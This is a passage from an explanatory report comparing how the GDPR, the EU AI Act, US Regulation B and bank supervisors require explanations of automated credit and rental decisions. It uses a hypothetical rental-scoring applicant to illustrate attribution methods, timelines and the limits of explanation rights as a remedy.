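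Suppose the applicant has the right. The company might send her the rental formula and argue that three multiplications are not "complex". This would probably fail, because the explanation must be intelligible to her and few applicants could make sense of a list of weights. The letter written for her earlier is much closer to what the CJEU described, because it names the data the model used and the changes that would have got her accepted. A letter about weak references would breach the ruling because the model never used references.

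If the company claimed that its weights were secret, an authority could let it withhold them but still require this letter. The letter's figures for rental history and income would reveal the relative size of two weights, as the section on audiences showed. An authority would probably accept that disclosure, since the applicant needs the figures to know what would have changed the result.

### Users and subjects of high-risk systems

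The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, who use them. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. For example, a letting agency that bought the rental system should learn from the instructions that the database has no foreign rental histories. Article 13 does not require a readable model. Its requirement is closer to what NIST calls interpretability than to what NIST calls explainability, because the deployer has to understand what the output means well enough to use it.

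Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, so a company can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

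The applicant would send her request to the letting agency. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the provider does not answer such requests but must use the Article 13 instructions to give the agency the information it needs. If those instructions are vague, the agency may be unable to give her a useful answer.

Neither article clearly covers rental scoring. The Act does not list tenant screening as a high-risk use, but it does list assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. A score based on income and late payments arguably measures creditworthiness. The rental formula may also be too simple to count as AI, because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression. A neural network doing the same job would count as AI.

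Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union changed the timetable, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sets out the new dates:

| Rules | Systems | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Classification as high-risk, and Article 13 | Those listed by use, such as credit, employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
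| Classification as high-risk, and Article 13 | AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | High-risk systems listed by use, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, formally |

The amendment did not change Article 86, so it still applies from its original date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Relying on Article 86 before then seems risky, because a claimant would have to persuade a court that the list of high-risk uses already has legal effect without the rest of those rules.

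The Act also exempts operators of systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company that launched a rental system in November 2027 and left its design unchanged could apparently avoid both articles indefinitely. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new tenants would count as a significant change.

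### Credit applicants in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or says they are available on request. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the legal test, which requires the reasons to be "specific", to be the principal ones, and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

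Renting a flat is not normally an application for credit, so suppose the same woman applies for a loan and the lender uses the rental formula. Her notice could list "length of rental history" and "late payments". According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it doesn't have to say that her rental history was too short or that 15 months would have been enough. But it must disclose a factor that mattered even if she can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

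As a tenant, she has different rights. If a landlord rejects her because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to identify the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. This would help her find the mistaken phone bill. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses a borrower after checking her rental history, her rights also depend on how the lender obtained the record.

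The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how Regulation B applies to complex models. In 2022, it said that an opaque model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders against simply picking the nearest reason from its sample form. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* quotes the bureau's warning that "overly broad, vague" or otherwise uninformative reasons break the law.

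The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the CFPB did not question the content of any of these documents in its withdrawal notice. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons because the Act and the regulation require it, but they no longer have a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply that duty to machine learning. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB repeated its earlier position in a new circular in May 2026, but the CFPB's web page showed no circular from 2026 when it was archived in June.

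Some states are adding their own duties. Under Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes.

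### Can attribution methods find the principal reasons?

The commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the reasons for a refusal based on a scoring model. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. For the rental formula, the first comparison gives the attributions calculated earlier. Suppose that applicants who only just passed had on average half a year of rental history, an income of 2.3 times the rent and 0.3 late payments, for a score of 0.87.

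| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rental history | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Late payments | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| Income-to-rent ratio | −0.4 | +0.16 |

The main reason changes from rental history to the late payment, and income is no longer a reason. The commentary allows both methods. The difference does little harm with three inputs, because the lender can mention both rental history and the late payment. But some models have far more than four inputs, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of comparison could then determine whether she hears about the late payment.

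CFPB examiners found car lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs, according to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*. The lenders had not validated that their methods for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Explanations can also be unstable. In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall warned that with many explanation methods, a minor change to one of a model's settings changes the explanation of every individual decision. They made an exception for Shapley values, though those also depend on the choice of comparison group.

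Attribution methods can therefore produce usable reasons if the lender justifies its comparison, applies it consistently and tests the results. A readable model lets the lender calculate the contributions exactly, which removes one source of error, but someone still has to choose the comparison. Regulation B does not require the counterfactual information that the CJEU suggested.

### Bank supervisors

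Bank examiners look at how a bank controls its models as a whole. The OCC's November 2026 examiner framework covers credit decisions, but a footnote describes it as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" (SI is the agencies' new term for AI) and refers to the principles of model risk management in OCC Bulletin 2026-13 for other models. A bank that used the rental formula would therefore mainly consult the bulletin, while one whose chatbot assessed applications would consult the framework.

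The OCC groups the framework's components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance means evidence that controls continue to work. The OCC describes these points as illustrative and tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot assessed loans, an examiner might ask what the bank allows it to do, who can overrule it, and whether an independent team has tested it. A bank could answer these questions well without being able to explain a particular refusal, but Regulation B would still require it to give that applicant accurate reasons.

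Explanations of models are more established in model-risk documents. Burt and Hall wrote in 2020 that the Federal Reserve's guidance at the time, SR 11-7, called for rigorous documentation of predictive models. Charts showing which inputs mattered most, and how the output changed with one input, were quickly becoming standard in these documents. Such charts are global explanations, which suit an examiner better than letters about individual refusals.

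The advocacy group Better Markets criticised the OCC framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Clear reasons would solve only part of this problem. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. An examiner would have to compare groups to detect this, even if every notice were truthful.

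### Mechanism, meaning or grounds to contest?

The table compares these rules with NIST's distinction between how a system works and what its output means. It adds a third kind of information, grounds to contest a decision, which NIST's two definitions don't cover.

| Rule | Mechanism | Meaning | Grounds to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied, in outline | Significance and expected consequences | The main purpose |
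| AI Act, Article 13 | Only as far as the deployer needs it | The main purpose | Indirectly, through the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role | The main elements of the decision | Useful for this, but the article creates no right to contest |
| Regulation B | Factors scored, without weights | Little | Can reveal errors or signs of discrimination |
| OCC framework for examiners | Testing and documentation | The system's purpose and permitted use | Independent challenge within the bank |

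Article 15(1)(h) requires the most, since the applicant should learn something about all three. Regulation B fits NIST's scheme worst. "Late payments" is a true and specific cause, but it describes hardly any of the mechanism and leaves the applicant to work out what it means for her. She can still check whether she paid late, which can be more useful to someone who wants a decision changed than understanding the model well.

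### A right to an explanation without a remedy

Critics object that an explanation may not lead to a better decision for anyone. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, partly because individuals seldom have the time and expertise to use such rights. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes similar, newer criticism from a Polish legal scholar, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and from three researchers in Germany, who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

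The German researchers' point applies to attributions. A contribution of −2.4 shows how much rental history counted, but not whether it should have counted that much. An accurate explanation can still alert the applicant to an error in her data. The law helps her most in that case, because the GDPR lets her have false data corrected and US law lets her dispute errors in a consumer report.

She has less hope if the data are right but the policy is unfair. Under the GDPR she may be able to ask for a human review, but Article 22 doesn't oblige the reviewer to change the result or the landlord to keep the flat free in the meantime. In the United States, Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender's policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A CFPB rule removed the test, effective 21 July 2026,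 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), which doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the changes. A borrower could therefore receive an accurate notice, use it to discover such a policy, and have no claim under the regulation.

It is hard to find direct evidence of how many people understand these notices or use them to get a decision changed. The CFPB examiners' findings cover whether lenders select accurate reasons, but not what happens after the notices arrive. Enforcement can also be slow. CK won a ruling in 2019, but in 2025 the CJEU sent her case back to the court in Vienna to decide what she should receive. Someone looking for a flat cannot wait that long. This is only one case, though, and it doesn't show how many disputes companies settle quickly by letter.

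A duty to give reasons may still protect people who never read them. According to American Banker, the CFPB says adverse-action notices both inform applicants and discourage discrimination. A lender that must give an accurate reason for every refusal has to find out what its model does, and an examiner can check whether it has done so.
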